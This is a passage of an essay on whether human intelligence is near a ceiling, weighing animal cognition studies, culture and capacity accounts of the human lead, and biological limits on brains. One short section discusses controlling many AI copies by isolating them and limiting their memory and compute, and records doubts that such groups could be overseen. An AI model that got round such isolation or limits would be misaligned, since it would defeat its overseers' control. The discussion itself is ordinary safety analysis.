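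The main criticism is that a bird could pass all these tests without thinking about the future. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiments with a model of learning by association. The simulated bird stores a value *v* for doing something when it meets a stimulus, and a value *w* for the stimulus itself. After each action, both values move towards the value of whatever comes next:

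Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap, *w*′ is any value that stimulus has acquired through learning, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. A bird that gets food from a person comes to value the person, and then the token it can give them. Lind set the value of the good food at 6 and that of the small treat at 2. The ravens had 35 training trials with the token, enough in this model to raise the token's value close to 6. They would then prefer the token to the treat on the first test, without picturing what happens the next day.

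Like the real ravens, Lind's simulated birds did worse when a treat was on the tray and were nearly perfect when there was no wait. The model underestimated how well ravens did with the stone, and Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out association as the explanation for the results. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) had answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future one can't currently perceive, in domains for which one has no predisposition. Lind's model also meets this definition, so meeting it doesn't settle whether ravens imagine the future.

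A later test is harder to explain by the value of a single object. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose a tool according to which apparatus they had just watched someone set up. Learning to pair each apparatus with its tool might still explain this. There is also evidence against the psychologist Euan Macphail's broader claim that association explains all intelligent behaviour in animals. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* points out that chicks with no earlier experience of such problems can find their way around a barrier, even though they must first move away from what they want.

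Even if Lind is right, ravens could still have general intelligence. A rule that gives value to whatever leads to food works equally well for stones, bottle caps and people. Lind also notes that AI programs that learn in a similar way have beaten human masters at chess and Go. A simple process might be enough for some of what general intelligence involves.

### Bonobos that combine calls

Human speakers can combine words so that one modifies the meaning of another. A "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly, not a bad person who also dances. Linguists call the capacity to build larger meanings out of smaller ones *compositionality*, and they call this kind *nontrivial*.

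Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to The New York Times (2025), Berthet made 400 hours of recordings, which included 567 single calls and 425 pairs, and filled in a 336-item checklist about the circumstances of every call. The team used the checklists to place the calls on a map of meaning, where two calls lie close together if bonobos make them in similar situations. It then compared the position of each pair with the positions of the two calls in it.

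Four kinds of bonobo call pair were compositional, and in three of them the meaning was more than the two calls' meanings added together. One of the three is a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use in tense social situations such as dominance displays. Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* roughly translates the peep as "I would like to…" and the whistle as "let's stay together." Berthet says the team doesn't know what the combination means.

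This uncertainty leaves other explanations possible. The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that the pairs may be idioms, like "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't come from their parts. The team thinks this is unlikely, because the pairs' meanings are related to those of their parts. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips thinks the method may measure something other than language, because bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, would seem to meet most of its criteria.

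The bonobo study observed only callers, but an earlier experiment with chimpanzees tested listeners. Simon Townsend, a co-author of the bonobo study, and his colleagues played chimpanzees a pair of calls that seems to warn of a snake. The animals looked towards the loudspeaker for almost a minute, but for only a few seconds when they heard either call alone, The New York Times reports. So the pair appears to mean something to other apes, at least in that one case.

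Even on the most generous reading, these calls are far simpler than human language. The team sorted them into a dozen types, which would allow 144 ordered pairs, but the bonobos used only 16 of those pairs often. People can keep nesting phrases inside other phrases, so there is no limit to what they can say. Townsend says the bonobos' calls are orders of magnitude less complex than human language. Johan Bolhuis, a neurobiologist, thinks we can learn nothing from the findings about how language evolved, because compositionality also requires rules for building phrases into larger units.

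### The memory test that people lost

Animals sometimes appear to be better than people at a mental task, and the best-known case is a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), showed three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring numerals scattered across a touchscreen. White squares soon covered the numerals, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A young male called Ayumu could do this with five numerals after seeing them for 210 milliseconds. None of the nine people tested came close to his accuracy.

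The comparison was unfair to the people. The chimpanzees' results came from 500 trials and the humans' from only 50, and Ayumu had already practised for many sessions. Two other people who practised the task became as accurate as he was, and two university students who practised in a separate experiment did substantially better than he did. Matsuzawa has since reported a chimpanzee that was correct 80% of the time with eight numerals, so practice may not fully explain how well chimpanzees do on this task. But the original claim that their memory is better than ours no longer has good support.

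A chimpanzee advantage in memory would not have mattered much for general intelligence anyway. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), which repeats the claim about memory, adds that chimpanzees did worse than people at imitation and at matching things across different senses. Like AlphaFold, a mind that beats people at one task but does worse at most others does not rival human general intelligence.

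### Do animals have a general factor?

Researchers can look directly for generality in animals' abilities instead of collecting examples of clever behavior. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's results. A similar factor in animals might be a sign of general intelligence.

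Several species seem to have a general cognitive factor. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the first factor accounts for 38% to 43% of the variation in mice's performance on five learning tasks. Most bird species tested gave similar results, although explaining the song sparrows' results took two factors. Across animal studies, the figure ranges from 30% to 60%, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*.

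These percentages make the correlations between tests seem stronger than they are. If *k* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, *r*, the first factor, calculated in the simplest way, accounts for a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With five tests, a share of 40% means a correlation of only 0.25, so mice that do well on one task are only a little more likely than others to do well on the next. Five uncorrelated tests would still give a share of 20%.

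Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this field in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They concluded that the results are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still need to show, especially in primates, that the statistical factor really measures it. One worry is that several tasks may draw on the same narrow skill. If animals solve all the tasks by association, those that form associations quickly will tend to do better on all of them, which produces a factor without any broader ability. Another worry is that a similar factor may have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that animals rely more on association in such tests, while people are more likely to look for a rule.

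Using *g* to decide whether animals have general intelligence has a more basic problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* describes how the members of a population differ, not how general any one of them is. If every crow could solve every problem equally well, their scores wouldn't differ, so there would be no correlations and no *g*, even though each crow would be as general as a mind can be. A species whose members can do only a few things could also have a strong *g*, if some members were slightly better than others at all of them. Finding *g* in mice therefore doesn't show that mice have general intelligence in the sense that matters for the first-species argument.

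### The case for a difference in kind

Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that he was wrong. They accept that our brains and bodies are continuous with those of other animals, but think there is a deep break between our minds and theirs.

On their account, many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason well about relations between relations, or about the role a thing plays regardless of what it looks like. An animal can learn to tell a card of identical shapes from a card of different shapes, but it might do so by noticing how varied the card looks. Someone who understands sameness can also see that two circles are alike in the way two stars are, and can apply the idea to two lawsuits. Penn and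 his colleagues find the same difference between humans and other animals in how they deal with causes, other minds and rules. They think language or culture alone could not explain it.

New Caledonian crows provide some support for the view that humans were first. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews growing evidence that these crows can't reason about causes they can't observe. So a crow that builds a four-piece tool may understand how the pieces fit together without understanding the forces involved.

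The chimpanzees with the stone are harder for this view to explain, because they seem to have treated one piece of evidence as bearing on another. Penn and his colleagues could reply that chimpanzees know from experience what a stone sounds like and don't need an abstract idea of evidence. The bonobo calls fit the view easily. Someone who understands "the dog bit the man" can swap the two nouns to describe a different event, because each noun fills a role. Nobody has found bonobos doing anything similar with their calls.

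The physicist David Deutsch draws an even sharper line, denying that animals create explanations at all. But a wide gap between living species is not enough to establish a difference in kind. Every other species on the human line since we split from the chimpanzees is extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, researchers might find that the differences between chimpanzees and humans are gradual.

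### First past the threshold

Suppose first that general intelligence is a matter of degree, so that a crow has a little, a chimpanzee more and a human much more. Then it makes no sense to ask which species had it first, just as it makes no sense to ask who was the first tall person. At every time in the past, some species was the most intelligent that had ever lived, and humans are the latest to hold that record. That alone doesn't show that the record will be broken, because some records can't be. No one can climb a higher mountain than Hillary and Tenzing did, since Everest is the highest on Earth.

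Animal intelligence does not undermine the argument if "first" means first past the technological threshold, since no crow or chimpanzee has started a technological civilisation, however well it reasons. It even supports the argument slightly, because the argument depends on intelligence having evolved gradually, and gradual evolution would leave some animals partly intelligent.

The reworded claim is also narrower, because starting a civilisation takes more than intelligence. Commenters on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, point out that dolphins have no limbs for fine work, and that octopuses die after mating and so can't teach their young. A species could be very intelligent and never build anything. As with the long wait before farming, our ancestors may have been clever enough to start a civilisation before the other conditions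 were in place. If so, being first is weaker evidence that we are near the bottom of the range.

If general intelligence is instead all or nothing, and some animals have it, then humans are one of many generally intelligent species, which may not all have inherited it from a common ancestor. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* argues that we can learn little from clever apes about how easily intelligence evolves, because they are our close relatives, whereas dolphins and octopuses became clever largely independently. Here too, humans were the first to cross the technological threshold, but not the first to have general intelligence.

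This view is also a problem for anyone who thinks that a general intelligence can't be surpassed. If chimpanzees and humans both have the all-or-nothing property, something else must explain why only humans have built telescopes. It might be memory, patience or the ability to learn from others. Whatever it is, one generally intelligent species has far outdone another, so having general intelligence does not by itself put a species at the maximum. Anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to argue that the whole difference comes from culture and that a single human mind is no better than a chimpanzee's, which is hard to believe because humans can learn algebra and chimpanzees can't.

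The last possibility is that only humans have general intelligence, in which case we were the first in both senses and AISafety.info's wording is correct. But the argument becomes weaker in another way, because we have only one example. Nobody can check how far above the minimum a first species usually arrives, and the difference in kind between humans and other animals may have come from a jump. On the earlier scale, with the threshold at 20 and the ceiling at 100, a species that climbs one point at a time will cross at about 20, but one that jumps from 15 to 75 will also be the first across and will already have covered most of the distance to the ceiling.

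A jump could have ended anywhere, and there is no particular reason to think it ended exactly at the maximum. The argument fails completely only if all general intelligences are equally capable, because the first would then be as good as any other. The differences between people count against this, since some learn new subjects much faster than others and solve problems that others can't.

The evidence best fits the view that general intelligence comes in degrees. Chimpanzees weigh evidence, but studies have shown this only with food in boxes. Crows can solve a new mechanical problem in minutes but seem to have no concept of unseen causes. These abilities look like partial versions of human ones, though a large jump could still have occurred between the last common ancestor and us.

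## If language and culture explain the human lead, is there room above it?

Humans send spacecraft to other planets and chimpanzees don't, although the two species shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago. Many people take this gap as evidence that the range of possible intelligence is very wide, and conclude that machines could surpass us by as much as we surpass other apes. If they are right, premise 5 of the first-species argument is probably true, and the ceiling is far above the technological threshold.

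The case for room above human intelligence is stronger if it rests on what caused the human lead over apes. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain was enough to produce science, another small change might produce something equally far beyond science. But that depends on the lead having come from something that can increase again. The size of the lead can't show by itself that there is room above us, because humans could be far ahead of apes and already be at the maximum.

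*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that its writer labels "free speculation", suggests that the human lead came from language. Only humans have complex language, which lets them exchange complicated ideas and build on what earlier generations learned. This would give a species a huge advantage even if its members were otherwise no cleverer than other primates. The writer hypothesizes that humans have an inborn ability to use language, which every other species lacks, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 on an unspecified scale. A species can gain language only once, so machines might become "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

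The writer adds that orangutans with language might, over time, outcompete humans without it. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have compared apes with children who have only begun to absorb a culture.

### Apes and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. They should have done better on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but only on tasks that involve other people if humans instead evolved special skills for learning from one another.

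The table gives the average share of correct answers, with a few of the individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution that a person demonstrates | 86% | 10% | 7% |
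| Gesturing to a person to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The averages are what we would expect if learning from others is the human speciality. But the social average weights three groups of tasks equally, and one group consists only of the copying task, which has just three problems. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social average shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on the physical tasks that required judging causes before acting. They therefore allow that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

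The study also compared children near the start of their mental development with apes that were mostly much further along, since the chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old and averaged ten. The researchers chose young children because reading and schooling change how people think. But a toddler who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee will keep improving for many years, and the study can't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from a growing brain.

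Equal scores on these tasks may also hide large differences in ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur, including mouse lemurs, whose brains are 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee. The lemurs did worse on the physical tasks overall but matched monkeys and apes on the social ones, leaving aside the copying task, which no lemur solved. On the two tasks about quantities, where guessing gives 50%, mouse lemurs scored 64%, children 67% and chimpanzees 68%.

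Fichtel and colleagues say their results cast doubt on a clear link between bigger brains and better cognitive skills. The tasks may instead be too simple to reveal what a bigger brain can do. Either way, the children's tie with the chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two species have equally powerful minds, because the same reasoning would imply that a child is hardly better with quantities than a mouse lemur.

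### Henrich's case for culture

The best-known case for culture comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over many generations, not from innate brainpower. Inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people often make the same discovery independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) describes a society as a collective brain.

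A larger population has more people to come up with ideas and is less likely to lose a skill when its few experts die. Culture also makes individuals better at solving problems, because it gives them tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that Winkler and colleagues studied American patents between 1880 and 1940 and found that counties with more people produced more patents *per person*, especially where residents' surnames were more varied. Among people with the same surname, those who lived in more diverse counties also patented more.

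These results are good evidence that a person's inventiveness depends on the people around them. But all the patent applicants had human brains, so we can't learn from the comparison what apes would achieve in a large and diverse population.

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that culture and brains grew together. As useful knowledge accumulated, individuals who could absorb more of it left more offspring, and over about 2 million years our ancestors' brains gained 56 billion neurons. They say these neurons were for learning from others and teaching them, not for solving problems alone.

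*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes further, saying that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". It argues that a powerful brain makes no progress without the right ideas to copy. One of its examples is that Europeans, whose brains were as good as ours, used Roman numerals for over a thousand years and got the better Hindu-Arabic system from outside.

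But the essay also says that evolution has prepared human brains to absorb culture quickly, and that larger brains probably learn more from the same information, as larger artificial neural networks do. These claims are hard to reconcile with a difference of "small to none", because an animal that learns more from the same lesson has a better mind for learning.

### Children who grew up without language

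If culture explains nearly all of the human lead over apes, a person who grew up without it should be no cleverer than an ape. *How Smart Are Humans?* cites "feral" humans who grew up among animals. As far as the writer knows, they were not obviously much better than apes at solving problems.

These cases are poor evidence. A commenter who looked for the best-documented ones found only children who might have had developmental disabilities. People who severely neglect a child tend to say they did so because the child didn't speak, so it is hard to know whether the silence caused the neglect or resulted from it. The post's writer cites Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language. Some researchers guessed that she was born with average intelligence, and at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse and had almost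 nothing to occupy her mind, either of which could have held back her development. The writer accepts that no strong conclusion follows and says the argument doesn't need one.

Even a perfect case would show only that a human brain needs culture to work well, not whether an ape's brain would do as well with the same culture.

### The case for greater capacity

Researchers have tried raising apes like human children. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a study that compared a child with a bonobo who had similar experience of language. From three months old, both learned to understand speech and to produce words on a keyboard of symbols. During nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

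The bonobo understood more language than he could produce. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, so he was using word order. He had more trouble when a request named two things, such as giving Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi infer that his working memory was limited. One bonobo and one child are a tiny sample, but other apes with more than four years of language training also averaged only about 1.6 words per utterance.

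Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans owe their lead to greater *information capacity*, the amount of information that a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit a single special ability such as grammar or reading other minds. They point to simple tasks on which humans are also far ahead. In one, the subject must learn that food is under the odd one out of three objects. To reach 90% accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96.

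Language may explain part of this difference, because a four-year-old already has words for "same" and "different". Chimpanzees who learn symbols for those ideas also get better at reasoning about them. Still, the young children learned about eleven times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the bonobo's results suggest that access to language does not make up for a lack of capacity.

More capacity can also make new kinds of learning possible. A learner who can hold only three items in mind can remember the first three letters of the sequence ABAB, but can't tell from them that "AB" repeats. A learner with room for four can notice the repetition, replace the sequence with a rule and predict what comes next. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, the rule was generally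 no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise the items.

The same reasoning applies above the human level. Adults struggle with "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it is grammatical and only nine words long. It means that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed.

 

Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend, and a mind with more capacity might see them easily. They also cite a theorem that computers with more memory, relative to the size of the input, can solve more problems. But those extra problems may not matter to anyone, and people can extend their own memory with pencil and paper.

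Capacity less easily explains why the two-year-olds tied with chimpanzees on physical tasks but beat them at copying. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning from others is more demanding than learning alone, because the learner can't set the pace. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied a three-stage solution. This result makes their answer plausible, though nobody has measured how much capacity each of Herrmann's tasks requires.

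If learning a culture takes intelligence, Henrich's account and this one are more alike than they seem. The extra neurons may have evolved for learning from others and may also be what lets people learn algebra.

### Could machines share knowledge better?

Commenters on *How Smart Are Humans?* argue that even if language and culture explain most of the human lead, machines could still go far beyond us, because human language is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge. Even the best teacher rarely produces a student who is as good, whereas a copy of a machine would have all the original's knowledge. Machines might also be able to merge their knowledge without putting it into words.

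Estimates that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite suggest how slow language is. Knowing a language takes about 12.5 million bits, and a learner takes in roughly 2,000 bits a day about word meanings. At that rate, learning them all would take about 17 years, but they would fit in a 1.6-megabyte file. A whole mind would need a far larger file, but copying it would still take much less time than raising a child.

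*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another forum discussion, raises the objection that accumulating knowledge *at all* may matter much more than doing it better. Chimpanzees pass on very little knowledge while we pass on a great deal, so improving on what we do may not bring another gain as large.

A simple model suggests that there is room above the human level, because better transmission keeps raising the amount of knowledge a species can accumulate. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and adds an amount *a* of its own. Knowledge then levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*). A species that keeps half levels off at 2*a*, one that keeps 90% at 10*a*, and one that keeps 99% at 100*a*. With perfect copying, knowledge grows without limit.

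The model leaves out where new knowledge comes from. *Limits to Learning* points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, overtook centuries of human experience in days because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. But most knowledge about the world requires observations and experiments, which take time however quickly the results spread. Copies of one mind might also be less inventive than the same number of different people, since Henrich and Muthukrishna find that groups innovate more when their members think differently from one another.

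### Are these advantages easier to control?

*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that machines would benefit from copying and from running faster, and expects that AI systems left unchecked would gain most of the power on Earth. But it says it matters whether they do so by better thinking or by other means. In Bostrom's terms, many fast copies of a human-like mind would be a collective and speed superintelligence, not a quality superintelligence.

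Such machines might be easier to limit. People could stop the copies from communicating while still getting useful work from each one, or make sure that a single copy was safe before letting it work with others. They could also restrict the copies' memory and computing power. A commenter objects that a group of AIs far smarter than any group of humans would be as hard to oversee as one brilliant machine. The writer largely agrees if the group interacts freely for a long time, so they still disagree mainly about whether people could and would keep the copies apart. People would have a strong incentive to let the copies work together, because much of their value would come from doing so.

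The writer's case also depends on how efficient human thinking already is. If no other method gets much more out of the same data and computing power, machines could improve on us mainly by using more of both, and whoever controlled those resources could slow them down. One commenter doubts that humans are so efficient, noting that a paper in 2000 described the benefits of a simple mathematical function for neural networks, but AI researchers ignored it for about a decade before rediscovering it. The writer replies that finding the best explanation for a large body of data is so hard computationally that even a very advanced AI would miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

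### What each account predicts

If the human lead came mostly from gaining language, we can't expect another gain of the same kind, and we can infer little from the gap between apes and humans about how far machines could go. This removes one reason to believe in a high ceiling, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is at the human level. The "AI geniuses" in the post would be more intelligent than we are.

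Henrich's account predicts that groups could get better at sharing knowledge, though more connection isn't always better. When everyone quickly adopts the same solution, a group can abandon an alternative that would have been better in the long run. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after the Model T beat them on price and range. Even *Limits to Learning*, which gives very little weight to individual brainpower, says that "of course" a machine could be more intelligent than a human, though it predicts that a shortage of data will hold the machine back.

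The capacity account gives the most reason to expect something smarter than us, because capacity can increase again. It is harder to predict how much smarter. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that the performance of artificial neural networks often follows a power law as the networks grow. For example, if a network ten times as large makes 20% fewer errors, one a thousand times as large still makes about half as many errors as the original. But some abilities appear abruptly, as the ability to notice a repeating pattern does when memory grows from three items to four. Nobody knows whether increasing capacity beyond the human level would bring more such abilities or only fewer mistakes.

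## What limits the human brain, and do those limits bind other minds?

If greater capacity gave humans their lead, something must have stopped that capacity from growing further. Brains need food, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and signals between neurons take time to arrive. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because they depend on one particular organ with particular constraints on its size, energy, speed and memory. Even groups of people with good technology depend on that organ. Other possible minds would escape some or all of its constraints, so Carlsmith thinks it very likely that they could learn and reason much better than we can.

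The argument depends on how much each constraint limits intelligence, and some limit it much more than others.

### Food

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). Gram for gram, the brain uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. In someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, the body uses about 97 watts, including about 19 for the brain. A newborn's brain uses 60% of the body's energy.

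An animal that uses this much energy on its brain has less for muscles, immunity and offspring, or has to find more food. Species with little use for a large brain tend not to have one. For example, bats that hunt in open air, where there are few obstacles, have relatively small brains.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, so doubling the number would take roughly another 500 kilocalories a day. A foraging ape that already spends much of the day eating might not find that much extra food, though most people today could get it from a large sandwich.

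### Birth

Human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size, compared with about 40% for chimpanzees. The traditional explanation is that walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, so a baby has to be born before its head gets too big to fit through. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this explanation.

In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that mothers give birth when they can no longer feed the fetus fast enough. A pregnant woman's body can sustain only a little over twice its resting energy use, and by nine months the fetus has brought her close to that limit. They calculated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would be enough for a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee, and later measurements found that wide-hipped people don't use more energy to walk or run.

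A caesarean section can get a large head past a narrow pelvis, but it can't raise the mother's metabolic limit. Whether the pelvis or the mother's metabolism sets the limit, it applies to the brain's size at birth, so an adult brain could still be larger if it grew for longer afterwards. However, Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a longer childhood used to be much more dangerous than it is now.

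### Neurons and wiring

A heavier brain doesn't always have many more neurons. Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In rodents, she found that neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about ten times as much. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

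The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and the count gives no reason to think it is the largest primate brain possible. If the pattern continued, a brain with twice as many neurons would weigh about three kilograms, which is less than an elephant's brain, at nearly five.

Elephants also help explain why size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but almost all of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, while ours has about 16 billion. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than any human, though they used a different counting method. If they are right, even the number of cortical neurons doesn't determine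 how intelligent an animal is.

Adding neurons also makes them harder to connect. Carlsmith gives the brain about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between them. An average neuron therefore has 1,000 to 10,000 connections and can reach at most one in ten million of the others directly. Signals to the rest have to pass through other neurons, and each step takes time.

Distance adds to the delay. The speed of a signal in an insulated nerve fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's width. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, a fibre that crosses it must be twice as wide to deliver its signal in the same time. The fibre is also twice as long, so it takes up eight times the space. The brain's volume also grows eightfold, so it has room for the same number of these fibres as before. But a primate brain of that size has about eight times as many neurons,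 so the share of them with a fast long-distance connection falls to about an eighth.

Evolution has coped with this problem surprisingly well. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their electrical rhythms stayed at much the same frequencies. One proposed explanation is that a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the extra distance. Jiang also discusses the idea that muscles set the pace. The proteins that contract muscles are similar in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar times, however large the animal.

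### Ten bits a second

People make deliberate choices slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Their calculation for a typist shows how the measure works. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and a word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

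Slow fingers could be the cause, so they also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning its arrangement takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits a second.

| Task | Bits per second |
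|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses are much faster. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister can't fully explain why so little of this reaches behaviour. Part of the reason is that the senses process many things in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that we inherited this from early animals whose brains steered them towards food, since an animal can only move in one direction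 at a time. According to Scientific American, they also suspect that the brain needs to switch often between tasks and combine information from different circuits.

The main criticism of Zheng and Meister is that they count only deliberate behaviour. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski have since published the objection, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their view that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious learning, but that doesn't answer a criticism about movement. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical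 stripes took in only about two bits about which angles are common in their world.

The rate also depends on the units counted. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if the units are sounds but about 13 if they are words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The estimate of 10 is best read as meaning tens of bits a second rather than thousands.

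However we count, the number measures how fast people choose, not how well. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so picking one conveys about five bits, whether the player is a grandmaster or a beginner moving at random. A mind without this limit would make more choices per second, but it would make better ones only where it could use the extra speed to compare more options before choosing, as it could in chess.

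The same estimate suggests that people don't run out of room for memories. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold at most about 50 terabytes, over ten thousand times as much. The real capacity is probably far lower, and a brain may store information very inefficiently, but more storage alone would do little for a mind that takes in information so slowly.

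### When more is worse

The drawbacks of a better brain discussed so far are that it needs more food and space and makes birth more dangerous. Too much of some mental abilities is also harmful, even without these drawbacks.

Take concentration. An animal picks berries from a bush, and they become harder to find as it goes on. Moving to the next bush takes *T* minutes. If it has picked *F*(*t*) berries after *t* minutes, its overall rate is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), and this is highest at the time *t*\* when

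*F*′(*t*\*) = *F*(*t*\*)/(*t*\* + *T*).

The animal should leave a bush when it is gathering berries there no faster than the animal's average for the whole trip, including walking. Suppose that *F*(*t*) = 100(1 − e^(−*t*/2)) and the walk between bushes takes four minutes. Leaving after one minute gives the animal 7.9 berries a minute, leaving after three gives it 11.1, and leaving after ten gives it only 7.1. An animal that kept its attention on one bush for ten minutes would therefore get less food than one that lost interest after three.

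Many mental tasks have this structure, because people have to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. That may be why drugs that improve attention don't help everyone. In one experiment, modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were poor at finding a word that links three others, but worsened the performance of people who were already good at it.

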